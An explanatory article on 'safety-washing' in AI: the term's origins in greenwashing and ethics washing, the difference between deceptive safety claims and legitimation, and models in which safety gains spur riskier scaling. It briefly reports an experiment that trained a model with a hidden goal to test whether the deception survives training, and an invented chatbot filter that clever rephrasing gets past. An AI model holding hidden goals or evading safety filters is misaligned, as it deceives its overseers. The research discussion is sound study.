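# Safety-washing and legitimation: deceptive safety claims and the cover that real safety research gives to AI scaling

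## What safety-washing is and where the word came from

Critics who accuse an AI company of safety-washing mean that talk about safety, or work on it, makes an AI project look safer than it is. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", the older charge against companies that advertise a concern for the environment that their business practices don't reflect. People who use the newer term disagree about whether a company has to intend to mislead.

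### Companies that warn of the technology and build it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their day. They have improved their models mainly by spending more on computing power and data, and they sell access to the results. Scaling means training and deploying ever more capable models in this way.

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways nobody wanted. Much of it is called alignment, which means getting a model to do what people ask of it. In July 2023, Vox reported from Anthropic's offices on one such project. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, was working on a version of the company's model Claude with two goals. Users knew that it was meant to give helpful answers, but not that it was also meant to use the word "paperclip"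 as often as possible. His team would then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training a model towards answers that human raters prefer, and check whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, warned him not to assume that it would, since simple deception might disappear in training.

Some of the people doing this work think the technology could end in catastrophe, and Anthropic's founders have given the fullest explanation of why they build it anyway. All seven had worked at OpenAI, and they said they left and started the company in 2021 because they wanted a firm that put safety first from the beginning. They argue that safety research needs experiments on the most advanced models. Kaplan, a theoretical physicist for fifteen years, told Vox that theorists "have no clue what's going on", though he immediately took some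 of that back. He also called safety research "very, very bottlenecked" by the lack of access to these models. Only a few rich companies can train them, so a group that wants to do the research may have to become one of those companies, with investors to satisfy and products to sell.

The Vox reporter said this account could seem more than a little self-serving. The founders responded by pointing to the company's structure. It is a public benefit corporation, which gives it some legal protection if shareholders sue it for failing to maximize profit, and a trust whose members hold no shares would eventually choose three of its five directors.

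At the time of that report Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that it began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an $81.3 billion share offering, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". Its signatories, who included Nobel laureates, accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while backing away from earlier commitments. This kind of complaint dates back to environmental campaigning in the 1980s.

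### Greenwashing and ethics washing

Jay Westerveld, an environmentalist and then a student, coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay. According to *What Is Greenwashing?*, by the American environmental group NRDC, he had visited a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse their towels to help the planet. Reusing towels also saved the hotel money, and at the same time the hotel was expanding close to sensitive island ecosystems. Some accounts date the term to the 1960s, but the 1986 date is better supported because it comes with a named author and an essay.

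Bowen (2014), in *After greenwashing*, compared two dictionary definitions of "greenwash". The Oxford English Dictionary defines it as "disinformation" that an organisation spreads in order to look environmentally responsible, and traces the word to "whitewash". Merriam-Webster's editors derive it from "brainwashing" and define it as expressions of environmental concern "especially as a cover for products, policies, or activities". The difference matters because only the second definition can include statements that are neither false nor misleading.

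Management scholars and economists later preferred narrow definitions of greenwashing because they are easier to model. Bowen singles out one by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, who define greenwashing as disclosing a company's good environmental news without fully disclosing the bad, so that its image is too favourable. Bowen thought the narrow definitions left something out. Her example is Walmart's green reception area, which involves no selective disclosure but would count as greenwashing in the older, more political sense.

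The word reached technology policy through "ethics washing", a term that Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner objected less to false claims than to the use of ethics as a substitute for regulation. He argued that policy makers agreed something must be done about technology but could not or would not regulate it, so they chose ethics as the easier option. He wrote that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'".

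Wagner's example was a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference panel how ethically the company behaved. She took no responsibility for the scandal in which DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead. Wagner also said that his picture was unfair to many proponents of ethical approaches, who "think long and hard" about them. He proposed six minimum criteria for identifying serious efforts, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a company's ethical commitments conflict with the law.

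By the end of 2019, the opposite fault already had a name, "ethics bashing", which means roughly writing off all ethical work as cover. Bietti (2020) used the term in the title *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, but agreed that technology companies were using the language of ethics to support deregulation and self-regulation.

The term "safety-washing" may date from the same period. A commenter on LessWrong later recalled hearing it often in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics. He thought this was mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack, but there is little public record of those conversations.

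### Scholl's butterflies and towels

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) brought the word into use among people who worry about advanced AI. Scholl posted it on 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. He had searched the forum and Google for the term beforehand and found little.

The two-page post opens with a butterfly preserve of about two acres that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. According to Scholl, Chevron spends little on upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that present the preserve as evidence of its environmental stewardship. Scholl took the spending claim from a book hostile to the company and wrote in a footnote that he would not be stunned if it were misleading, though he had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist.

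The preserve does some good. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *5-year Review for El Segundo blue butterfly* (2021) puts its area at 1.3 acres and counts of the endangered butterfly there at anywhere from dozens to a few thousand. When the federal government listed the species as endangered in 1976, people knew of only two populations, and according to the Western Governors' Association, one of them lived on Chevron's plot beside its refinery.

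The advertising also seems to have worked. Chevron's "People Do" campaign began in 1985 and told short stories about particular wildlife projects. In *Campaigning for the outdoors*, an article in the market-research trade publication Quirk's, Chevron's manager of opinion research, Lewis Winters, describes how the company measured the effect. Interviewers asked people about several companies, questioned the same people a year later, and compared how opinions had changed among those who had noticed the advertisements and those who had not. Winters said the public ranked Chevron first among oil companies on the environment where the campaign ran, but not elsewhere.

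This is the company's own account, and the campaign ran mostly where Chevron sold petrol or had facilities, so familiarity could explain some of the gap between places. He also said that Chevron had spent "an awful lot of money" on making its refineries cleaner and that the public gave it less credit for that than for cheaper things, which is harder to attribute to self-interest.

Scholl's other example is the hotel sign that discourages guests from having their towels washed. He guessed that such signs do a little net good for the environment. Although the most central cases of greenwashing involve deception, he was sure that people who earnestly care put up some of these signs. But he thought hotels might worry less about wasted water if utilities cost less, and Chevron might think less about butterflies if environmental regulation cost it less.

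He defined greenwashing as a company giving a misleadingly flattering picture of its or its products' effect on the environment, then applied the idea to AI. Alignment was attracting money and attention, and he expected that as the field grew, more people would have a reason to portray their projects as "more alignment-friendly than they are". He proposed the term "safetywashing" for this because he thought people more easily notice and avoid something once it has a name.

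Scholl's one AI example was an unnamed new company. It planned to train models to operate every API in the world (the interfaces through which programs use one another) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As he understood the reasoning, the work would collect feedback about what people want and help AI systems act in the physical world, as people often wish they could. He guessed that the project did safety more harm than good, but added that he had spoken to nobody there and might be missing something.

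The post that established the word already contained two ideas. One is the misleading picture of a project. The other is something that helps a little but also improves the company's standing, such as the small preserve that does shelter butterflies or the towel sign that a sincere person put up.

Readers almost immediately extended the word to cover misleading the people who do the work. A commenter who had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament wrote that these people, himself included, come to believe they are contributing when they are not. Scholl shared the worry. He thought people often persuade themselves that building more capable systems will somehow help safety, merely because an organisation's leaders pay lip service to it.

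As a remedy, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suggested that researchers who claim a paper reduces the risk of human extinction should attach a questionnaire explaining how. Another commenter, who remembered the ethics forms in undergraduate psychology, expected researchers to treat the questionnaire as a box-ticking exercise and feared it would produce more safetywashing. One of Hendrycks's employees answered that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to criticize. In 2024 Richard Ren, Hendrycks and others gave the word a statistical definition, based on how closely scores on safety tests correlate with models' general capability.

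### "Beware safety-washing"

Six months after Scholl's post, Lizka Vaintrob published a longer treatment, *Beware safety-washing* (2023), on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. She had drafted it before she came across his post. She says a company safety-washes when it leads people to believe, wrongly, that its products or actions are safe, or that it makes safety a high priority. This is broader than making a false claim about one piece of research because it includes people's impression of the whole company.

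She then listed things a company might do. It might choose whichever approach to safety suits it best, or say "safety" when it means other qualities the public likes, such as freedom from bias. It might start a safety team and show it off to the press but give it little power. Or it might encourage the idea that worries about AI are crazy. She acknowledged that some of these could be better than nothing.

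Vaintrob named four harms, which she thought greenwashing and the "humane" labels on meat and eggs cause as well:

- Confusion. Words lose their meaning and people lose track of what matters, like those who want to help the climate and put their effort into towels.
- Accidental harm. People take jobs at a harmful company, or give it money, because they do not know what it does.
- False security. Everyone believes the problem is in better hands than it is, and so prepares less for it.
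- Thwarted incentive. A company that can win approval with a label has less reason to do the expensive work that would earn it.

One commenter thought the analogy with greenwashing did not hold. He argued that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but because nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, it is very hard to show that a company is taking the wrong one. He feared that the word would become "a bludgeon" against people who favour a different approach. His example was a researcher who finds the arguments about extinction flimsy and works instead on dangers from present systems. That researcher is making AI safer by any ordinary meaning of the phrase, but could still be accused of safety-washing. Vaintrob called this a good point, though she doubted that people know the right approach to food or the climate as well as he implied.

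Another commenter wrote that what had happened at Google and OpenAI was "much worse than safety washing", because the mere existence of safety teams at these companies had placated the people most worried about AI. He did not claim that the teams' research was bad or that anyone had lied about it.

Oliver Habryka, who manages LessWrong, wrote in a later review of Scholl's post that he had used the term every week or two for a year. By September 2026 it had spread well beyond the forums and reached a Turkish business newspaper. The columnist in Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ* argued that an AI company's admission of the danger becomes a licence to keep producing that danger. Critics can make a similar argument without doubting anyone's sincerity. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies,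 said that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", and that they also happen to suit firms with cheaper rivals close behind.

"Safety-washing" covers two accusations. The first, deceptive safety-washing, is that a developer wins support by making false or misleading claims about how much some piece of work improves safety. The second, legitimation, is that a developer's safety work makes people more willing to accept its AI scaling, even when the work is real and the developer describes it truthfully.

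## How legitimation differs from deception

Deceptive safety-washing and legitimation can both lead people to tolerate more AI scaling than they otherwise would. Deception does this by giving them a false belief about a developer's safety work, while legitimation can do it even when everything they believe about that work is true.

Suppose a company called Halden sells a chatbot and has built a filter to stop it from helping anyone make a dangerous virus. In Halden's own tests, the filter blocks two in three requests, and the rest get through with clever rephrasing. Lawmakers have drafted a bill that would require an outside inspection before a company releases a new model. Halden can describe its filter accurately or misleadingly, and either way the lawmakers may or may not soften the bill.

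| What Halden tells lawmakers | What the lawmakers do | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading: the filter stops these requests | They believe it and drop the bill | Deceptive safety-washing |
| Misleading: the filter stops these requests | They have seen a newspaper get past the filter, and keep the bill | A failed attempt at deceptive safety-washing |
| Accurate: the filter blocks two requests in three | They admire the work and the candour, and drop the bill | Legitimation |
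| Accurate: the filter blocks two requests in three | They welcome the filter and keep the bill | Safety research that leaves acceptance where it was |

Real cases can involve both. Halden might exaggerate to lawmakers who discount whatever companies tell them, but who drop the bill because the true part of the story impressed them. Halden tried to deceive them, but the exaggeration didn't produce their support, so the support is a case of legitimation. Halden could also deceive them without saying anything false. If it mentions only the test in which its filter did best, the lawmakers may come away believing something false, as viewers of Chevron's butterfly advertisements may have done.

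Nothing in the table depends on what Halden's managers intended. If an engineer misread a chart and the company repeated the mistake in good faith, lawmakers would hold the same false belief as if someone had lied to them. Intent matters for blame, and it helps predict whether a company would continue its safety work once that work stopped helping its image. But outsiders can rarely see intent, and scaling gains the same acceptance either way. Berjon, who writes about technology and ethics, treats ethics washing as deliberate and calls its sincere counterpart "ethicswishing", the belief that people who are committed to being ethical and understand technology are well equipped for the task. He thinks ethicswishing is more pernicious.

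### Sportswashing

The closest parallel outside technology is probably sportswashing, because the sport is real. *Sportswashing* (Fruh, Archer and Wojtowicz, 2022) defines it as using an association with sport to change how other people attend to a moral violation for which the sportswasher is responsible. Its main example is Qatar, which was about to host the men's football World Cup in stadiums built by migrant labourers, many of whom had died during the preparations. The tournament could improve Qatar's reputation without giving spectators any false beliefs.

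Fruh and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. The sport can distract people from the violation. If the first page of search results for "Qatar" is all football, fewer people reach the pages about human rights. The sport can also minimise the violation, so that people hear about it but think it is less urgent than it is. Or it can normalise the violation, so that some people stop seeing it as one.

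Normalising can work through a halo effect, in which fans who love a club come to think better of its owner. It can also work through the club's community, whose members defend the owner as one of their own, especially against outsiders.

Distraction depends on people not knowing things, so better information would undo it. Normalising does not depend on ignorance, and the parallel with AI is most useful here. Safety research is a poor distraction because so much of it concerns what models do wrong, but it may be much better at normalising. If serious people study how to control dangerous systems at the company that builds them, building them can start to look like any other hazardous industry, with its own specialists and conferences.

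Fruh and colleagues count deliberate, strategic use of sport among the features of a typical case of sportswashing. They admit that a third party will often find this hard to judge, though people guess at each other's motives all the time. One of their cases is the 1978 World Cup in Argentina. Argentina won the right to host in 1966, ten years before the military dictatorship took power, so the generals inherited the tournament and then used it to present the country as stable and united. Similarly, the founders of a company's safety team could have acted only out of worry about the technology, and the company's lobbyists might have found the team useful years later.

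The analogy with sportswashing fails in two places. First, a football match does nothing for the labourers who built the stadium, but Halden's filter does stop some people from getting help with a virus, so the company may deserve part of the goodwill it gains. Second, Fruh and colleagues reserve the word "sportswashing" for those who are responsible for an injustice, which excludes a state that merely polishes its image through sport. People disagree about whether scaling AI is wrong, and the word "legitimation" is neutral on that question. It means only that safety work made people more accepting of scaling, and someone who supports scaling could agree that this happened.

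### What acceptance is, and whose it is

Sociologists have studied this kind of acceptance since the 1970s. Their most widely used definition comes from Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), which defines legitimacy as a general belief that what an organisation does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards that a society has built up and shares. Suchman and three colleagues revised this definition in *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016). They dropped "desirable" because it invites confusion with status and reputation, and defined legitimacy as perceived appropriateness.

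Their change is also useful in discussing AI. A person can admire Anthropic more than its competitors, which is a matter of reputation, and still think that no company should build what it builds. Legitimation, as used here, concerns whether building the technology is acceptable.

Suchman distinguished three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when an investor accepts scaling because it pays. Moral legitimacy rests on moral approval. Cognitive legitimacy rests on people taking an activity for granted because it is familiar or easy to understand. Safety research could contribute to any of these, but cognitive legitimacy is the hardest to notice because it doesn't require anyone to endorse anything, only that people stop thinking of alternatives.

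Deephouse and colleagues also describe four states an organisation can be in: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. "Accepted" means people take the organisation for granted, while "proper" means they have examined and approved it. Their example is a long-established food company. Its customers never think about whether it should exist, but government inspectors check it regularly, so its standing with them is less secure. Frontier developers are debated, at least among the people who sign open letters about them. The worry about legitimation is that good safety work could help them become accepted without anyone properly examining whether they should be.

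Deephouse and colleagues use a distinction from Hirsch and Andrews (1984) that shows how this could come about. A performance challenge is a claim that an organisation does its job badly, while a value challenge questions whether anyone should be doing that job. "Your filter misses a third of the requests" is a performance challenge, and Halden can answer it by building a better filter. "Nobody should be building this model" is a value challenge, which a better filter answers only if it removes the danger the critic had in mind. Even if it doesn't, the better filter may still persuade people to stop raising the matter.

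Sometimes acceptance doesn't depend on results. Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations which adopt the practices their society thinks proper become more legitimate and more likely to survive, whether or not those practices are immediately effective. If a safety team becomes something every respectable AI company has, having one will win a company acceptance before anyone asks what the team has achieved. Such cases don't clearly meet either definition. The company may have claimed nothing misleading, yet people support it because they wrongly assume that the team has made its models much safer.

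Legitimacy always depends on an audience, and a frontier developer has several:

- Regulators can delay or forbid a release. Balkan (2021), a critic of the technology industry, complained that policymakers invite people who work on "Ethics in AI" at Google and Facebook to help them write technology regulation, though anybody who claimed to work on environmental ethics at ExxonMobil "would get laughed out of the room". Nobody hides who employs these people. Balkan's only explanation was that the public does not see Google or Facebook as being as bad as an oil or tobacco company.
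- The public votes and buys the products, and can make life difficult for a company it distrusts.
- Recruits decide whether to give a developer their labour. Someone who fears advanced AI might refuse to join a company that had no safety team.
- Investors pay for the computing power.
- Existing staff need to go on feeling that their work is defensible. Berjon lists this among the purposes of ethics washing, which he thinks companies use partly to reassure employees that they needn't be ashamed of being overpaid.

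These audiences don't always react the same way. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* covers the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business. It also warned about disagreements over the positions it takes, or fails to take, on political and social questions. A firm line on safety might please recruits but irritate a government. So an accusation of legitimation is incomplete unless it identifies whose acceptance increased.

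### Warranted and unwarranted legitimation

When a company makes its product less dangerous, it is reasonable for people to become more accepting of it. Legitimation is warranted as long as the added acceptance doesn't exceed what the real reduction in risk justifies.

*Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) reports that management scholars call an action legitimate in two different senses, either because the people concerned perceive it as meeting their normative expectations or because it does meet them. There is a related distinction between acceptance, which depends on perception, and whether that acceptance is warranted, which also depends on the facts. Here, the test of whether acceptance is warranted is how much risk is reduced, which is narrower than whether all of people's expectations are met.

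A real improvement, honestly reported, can still produce unwarranted acceptance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, a lawmaker would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new model leads to a deadly outbreak. Without the filter, Halden's model carries a chance of 3 in 1,000. The filter blocks two requests in three, and if the danger falls in proportion, the chance drops to 1 in 1,000. She can then withdraw her objection, and the legitimation is warranted. But if the chance without the filter were 30 in 1,000, the same filter, with the same test results, would lower it to 10 in 1,000, still ten times her limit. If she withdrew her objection because a two-thirds reduction sounds impressive, the added acceptance would be unwarranted by her own standard, even though Halden had told her nothing false about its filter.

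Safety work can also make people more accepting of dangers it doesn't address. The filter doesn't stop a model from breaking into computers, so it gives a lawmaker who worries about both viruses and hacking no reason to worry less about hacking. Comparing companies can lead to a similar mistake. If Halden is more careful than its competitors, that is a reason to work for Halden rather than for one of them, but it doesn't show that any of these companies should be training the next model.

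No one has figures like these for frontier AI. Estimates of the danger differ enormously, and so do opinions about how much of it current safety research removes. Two people may therefore agree that a company's research has made regulators more relaxed, but disagree about whether the regulators had good reason to relax. It is easier to find out whether acceptance rose than whether the rise was warranted, and evidence that it rose should not be treated as evidence that the rise was unwarranted.

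### The disclosure test

One way to tell deception from legitimation is to ask whether the added acceptance would survive if the audience knew every relevant fact about the work. If it would disappear, it depended on ignorance or false belief. If it would survive, it is legitimation, and if only some of it would survive, both are present. This disclosure test is this reference's own and is not established in the literature.

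Halden's claim that its filter stops dangerous requests is an easy case. If the lawmakers brought the bill back after learning that one dangerous request in three gets through, that would show that their support for Halden had come from the misleading claim.

Anthropic's share sale is a harder case because the law required the company to disclose its risks before selling shares. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages list risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards and oversight, and that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The founders' letter to prospective shareholders repeated that avoiding AI's dangers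 was a large part of why they had started the company.

David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the technology could outpace safety. Investors bought the shares anyway, in the offering that Mint reported. At first reading, therefore, their acceptance passed the disclosure test.

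That reading is too quick, partly because the disclosure may have been incomplete. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read the filing closely and thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. In his view, it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company said little about the risks to anyone other than investors, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

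Investors may not have paid much attention to the warnings either. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public routinely list many risks, so investors may have skimmed them. The most serious difficulty is that investors may have wanted only a good return. In that case Anthropic's safety work won it no extra acceptance, and there is none for the test to classify. The sale is decent evidence that a company can raise a very large sum after warning of catastrophe, but poor evidence of why people invested.

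The test fails completely in some situations, such as when people agree on the facts but weigh them differently. Two lawmakers might both know everything about Halden's filter and still disagree about whether it justifies letting the company go faster. No further disclosure will settle that. Critics may also be tempted to say that anyone who really understood the facts would object, which counts their own values among the "relevant facts".

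A halo can survive full information as well. In March 2022, during a moment of applause in support of Ukraine, some Chelsea Football Club supporters chanted the name of the club's owner, Roman Abramovich, a Russian oligarch with deep ties to Vladimir Putin. The invasion was the biggest story in the world, so it is hard to see what further disclosure could have told them. Fruh, Wojtowicz and Archer later argued in *Fans and Fanaticism* that the way fans are devoted to a club explains the power of sportswashing, and they compared that devotion to membership of a cult. The disclosure test correctly classifies the chanting as legitimation, since nobody had tricked these supporters, but their acceptance may still have been unwarranted even though it survived disclosure.

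Failing the test doesn't prove that anybody lied, either. People can overrate a safety team even if its employer hasn't misled them. Some of the relevant facts may also be unknown. For example, a company can't disclose how much a training method reduces the chance of catastrophe if nobody has worked that out. In practice, the most anyone can do is give some people a fuller account than others and see whether their views differ.

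### What would count against a claim of legitimation

Defenders of AI companies can fairly object that legitimation is too easy to allege. If critics treat weak safety research as proof of fraud and good safety research as proof that a company wants cover, then no safety research could ever count against the accusation, and the accusation is not worth much.

Bietti had a similar worry about the debate over technology ethics, and she traces "ethics bashing" to three misunderstandings. Critics see philosophy as a communications strategy that provides a façade for unethical behaviour, treat it as an alternative to political representation and organising, and dismiss it as ivory-tower theorizing about problems that need practical solutions. Bietti sees ethics as a form of inquiry that helps people judge competing policies, and she argues that critics shouldn't confuse it with the boards and self-regulatory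 schemes that companies set up in its name.

Someone who dismisses all safety research at AI companies as a façade makes the same kind of mistake. The charge of legitimation can't be that sweeping, because it depends on the research being real. Real research can also help a company's opponents. In the invented example, Halden tested its filter and published the result, and that is the only reason lawmakers know that a third of the dangerous requests get through.

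Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, accepts that people should challenge superficial ethical labels, but warns that criticism of AI easily becomes a way to obscure our own responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody.

Legitimation is a claim about cause and effect, which answers the objection. A good deed counts as legitimation only if it leads people to accept more scaling, and often it may not. This definition is stricter than the one Fruh and colleagues give for sportswashing, which depends on what the sportswasher is trying to do and so includes attempts that fail.

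Several findings would count against the claim that real safety research legitimates scaling. Researchers could give a truthful account of a company's safety work to some people, chosen at random, and an account of something unrelated to others. If the first group were no more willing to let the company train bigger models, that would be evidence against legitimation among people like them. So would finding that readers came to like the company more but wanted legal limits on scaling just as much as before. Among recruits, it would count against the claim if those who joined a developer would have done so for the pay and the interesting problems even if it had done no safety work.

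Safety work might even make people warier. Much of it is bad news about the models, and Anthropic's candour in its filing led to the CBS News headline "What could possibly go wrong?" Fruh and colleagues expected that Qatar's attempt at distraction might well backfire if players and coaches at the World Cup kept talking about labour abuses. Similarly, a developer whose researchers keep publishing alarming results could find that regulators tighten the rules because of what its own staff have told them.

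Critics also need to say in advance what they would count as evidence. Deephouse and colleagues quote Pfeffer and Salancik, who wrote in 1978 that legitimacy is easier to recognize when it is missing, because "comments and attacks will occur". On that view, protests that continue or grow after a company publishes good safety work are some evidence that the work has not gained it much acceptance. If a critic treats the protests as proof that the company is dangerous, and any later quiet as proof that its safety work has made everyone complacent, the accusation cannot be tested.

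## Models of when real safety progress leads to more risk

If honest safety work makes people more willing to accept scaling, it does net harm when the extra scaling adds more danger than the work removes. A short calculation gives the point at which the two amounts are equal.

### The break-even point

Let k be the scale of a company's activity, meaning how many models it trains and deploys and how powerful they are. Let s be the share of the hazard that safety work removes from each unit of that activity. Total risk is then

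R = k(1 − s).

Before any safety work, set k at 1, so that R is also 1. If the work removes a share s of the hazard and causes scale to grow by a fraction g, the risk becomes (1 + g)(1 − s). This equals 1 again when

g = s/(1 − s).

Modest safety improvements are much easier to cancel than large ones. If safety work removes 10% of the hazard, 11% more scaling cancels the benefit. If it removes 30%, it takes 43% more scaling, and if it removes 50%, it takes 100% more. The filter at Halden, the invented company from the previous section, blocks two dangerous requests in three, so Halden would have to triple its activity to cancel the filter's benefit.

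Only the scaling that safety work causes should count against it. Suppose a company doubles its activity in a year in which its safety team removes 30% of the hazard per unit of activity. Risk rises from 1 to 1.4. But if activity would have grown by 90% without the team, risk would have reached 1.9. The team caused about 5% more activity, far below the 43% needed to cancel the reduction in hazard.

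The formula also simplifies by assuming that risk grows in proportion to scale. If doubling the scale quadrupled the risk, a 41% increase in scale would cancel a safety measure that removes half the hazard. It also assumes that the measure works equally well at every scale, but a filter that works on this year's model may fail on a stronger one.

### Three ways safety work can cause scaling

Halden's filter could lead to more scaling in three ways. Hospitals that were afraid of the old chatbot might buy the new one, and Halden could spend the revenue on a bigger model. This is technical enabling, where safety work makes a model more useful or easier to sell, as reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably did. Halden's managers might also release a powerful model that they would have held back without the filter. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protective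 measure has made each unit of activity safer. The third way is legitimation, which would happen if lawmakers dropped their inspection bill because they admired the filter.

These effects multiply. If they raised Halden's activity by 20%, 30% and 30%, it would slightly more than double (1.2 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 2.03). That would cancel a measure that halves the hazard, though none of the three effects would come close to doing so alone.

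A remedy for one of the three does little about the others. Halden could publish every weakness of its filter, which might keep lawmakers from overrating it, but hospitals would still buy the chatbot. If Halden funded only research with no commercial use, lawmakers might admire it even more. And if lawmakers ignored the research completely, managers could still treat it as a reason to release the stronger model. A binding limit on scaling would work against all three because it keeps k down regardless of what is raising it.

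### One company with no rivals

Most of the published theory is about risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the simplest model. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single company that takes the existing amount of safety work, S, as given and chooses how much capability, C, to deploy. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The company's expected payoff is

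e^(−C/S) × (C + b),

where catastrophe counts as zero and b is how much better life without the AI would be than catastrophe. The company does best by choosing C = S − b, or no capability at all if S is smaller than b.

When b is zero, the company raises capability exactly in step with safety work, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at about 37% however much safety work anyone does. Doubling S halves the hazard per unit of capability, but the company then doubles its capability. When b is above zero, which the post's author thinks is more typical, more safety work lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The middle columns below show this for b = 1.

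| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no upper limit | Risk of catastrophe | Capability chosen, upper limit of 3 | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 12 | 11 | 60% | 3 | 22% |
| 30 | 29 | 62% | 3 | 10% |

When S is 1, the technology is too dangerous to be worth using, so nobody is harmed. The post compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and fewer aeroplanes would crash.

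Aviation also shows why the result isn't general. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work made it much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. The last two columns add a similar limit by assuming that capability above 3 is not worth building. As safety improves, risk then rises at first and falls once the company reaches the limit.

The model can also include a company that overrates its safety work. If S is 4 but the company believes it is 8, it chooses a capability of 7 instead of 3, which raises the risk from 53% to 83%. One commenter connected this to safety-washing, arguing that a project may do more harm than good if people think it has reduced risk much more than it has, so it is worth correcting that belief.

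Another commenter objected that safety work can backfire this way only if companies are showing "meaningful restraint", meaning that fear of disaster keeps them well below what they would otherwise build. He did not think they were, and companies already going as fast as they can have no caution to relax. He added that much technical safety research helps people agree on how high the risk is, which could make them more careful. The post's author agreed that companies were showing little restraint at the time but saw a good chance that they would show more as AI systems became more dangerous. The author also expected risk compensation to usually be partial, partly because companies take time to respond to safety work and risk is lower in the meantime.

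### Rivals in a race

Competition gives companies and governments another reason to use safety gains to deploy more powerful technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states racing to deploy a risky technology such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −e if it loses, where e (between 0 and 1) measures the enmity between the rivals.

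In one of their examples, e is 0.3, so losing is less than a third as bad as disaster. If one state is ahead, neither state deploys the powerful version when its disaster risk is above about 20%, and both deploy it when the risk is below about 17%.

The change in the states' behaviour can outweigh the improvement in safety. With the same values and the two states level with each other, the model gives an overall disaster risk of about 9% when the powerful version carries a 22% risk. If engineers reduce that 22% to 20%, both states switch to the powerful version, and the overall risk rises to about 21%. Engineers would have to cut the powerful version's risk to roughly 8% to bring the overall risk back to 9%. Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous stable pattern of behaviour available, so the increase in risk doesn't depend on the rivals failing to coordinate.

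Safety research reduces risk more reliably when rivals are fiercer. States that hate losing will deploy the powerful version of a technology anyway, so making it safer lowers the risk without changing their decision. Stafford and colleagues therefore don't recommend abandoning safety research. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states use it instead.

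Trager and Dafoe also worked on a model of competing companies that choose how much safety to trade for performance, which became a web app. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) imagine that researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems are as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that the companies may have used the breakthrough to build riskier, more powerful systems and outcompete one another.

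Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, describes an exception. A company that cares little about safety may already be at the "performance boundary", where any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. It can't trade extra safety for more performance, so safety improvements make its systems safer. For a company that is already somewhat careful, only the largest improvements are guaranteed to help.

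In a footnote, Modeling Cooperation adds that safety improvements can increase total risk in this model only under two restrictive assumptions, and calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It expects competition to cancel out some or all of the benefit, which is much less alarming than the jump from 9% to 21%. Part of that jump may come from giving each state only a few versions to choose from, so that a small change in safety can produce a large change in behaviour.

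Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In such races, competitors are especially tempted to use a safety improvement to go faster.

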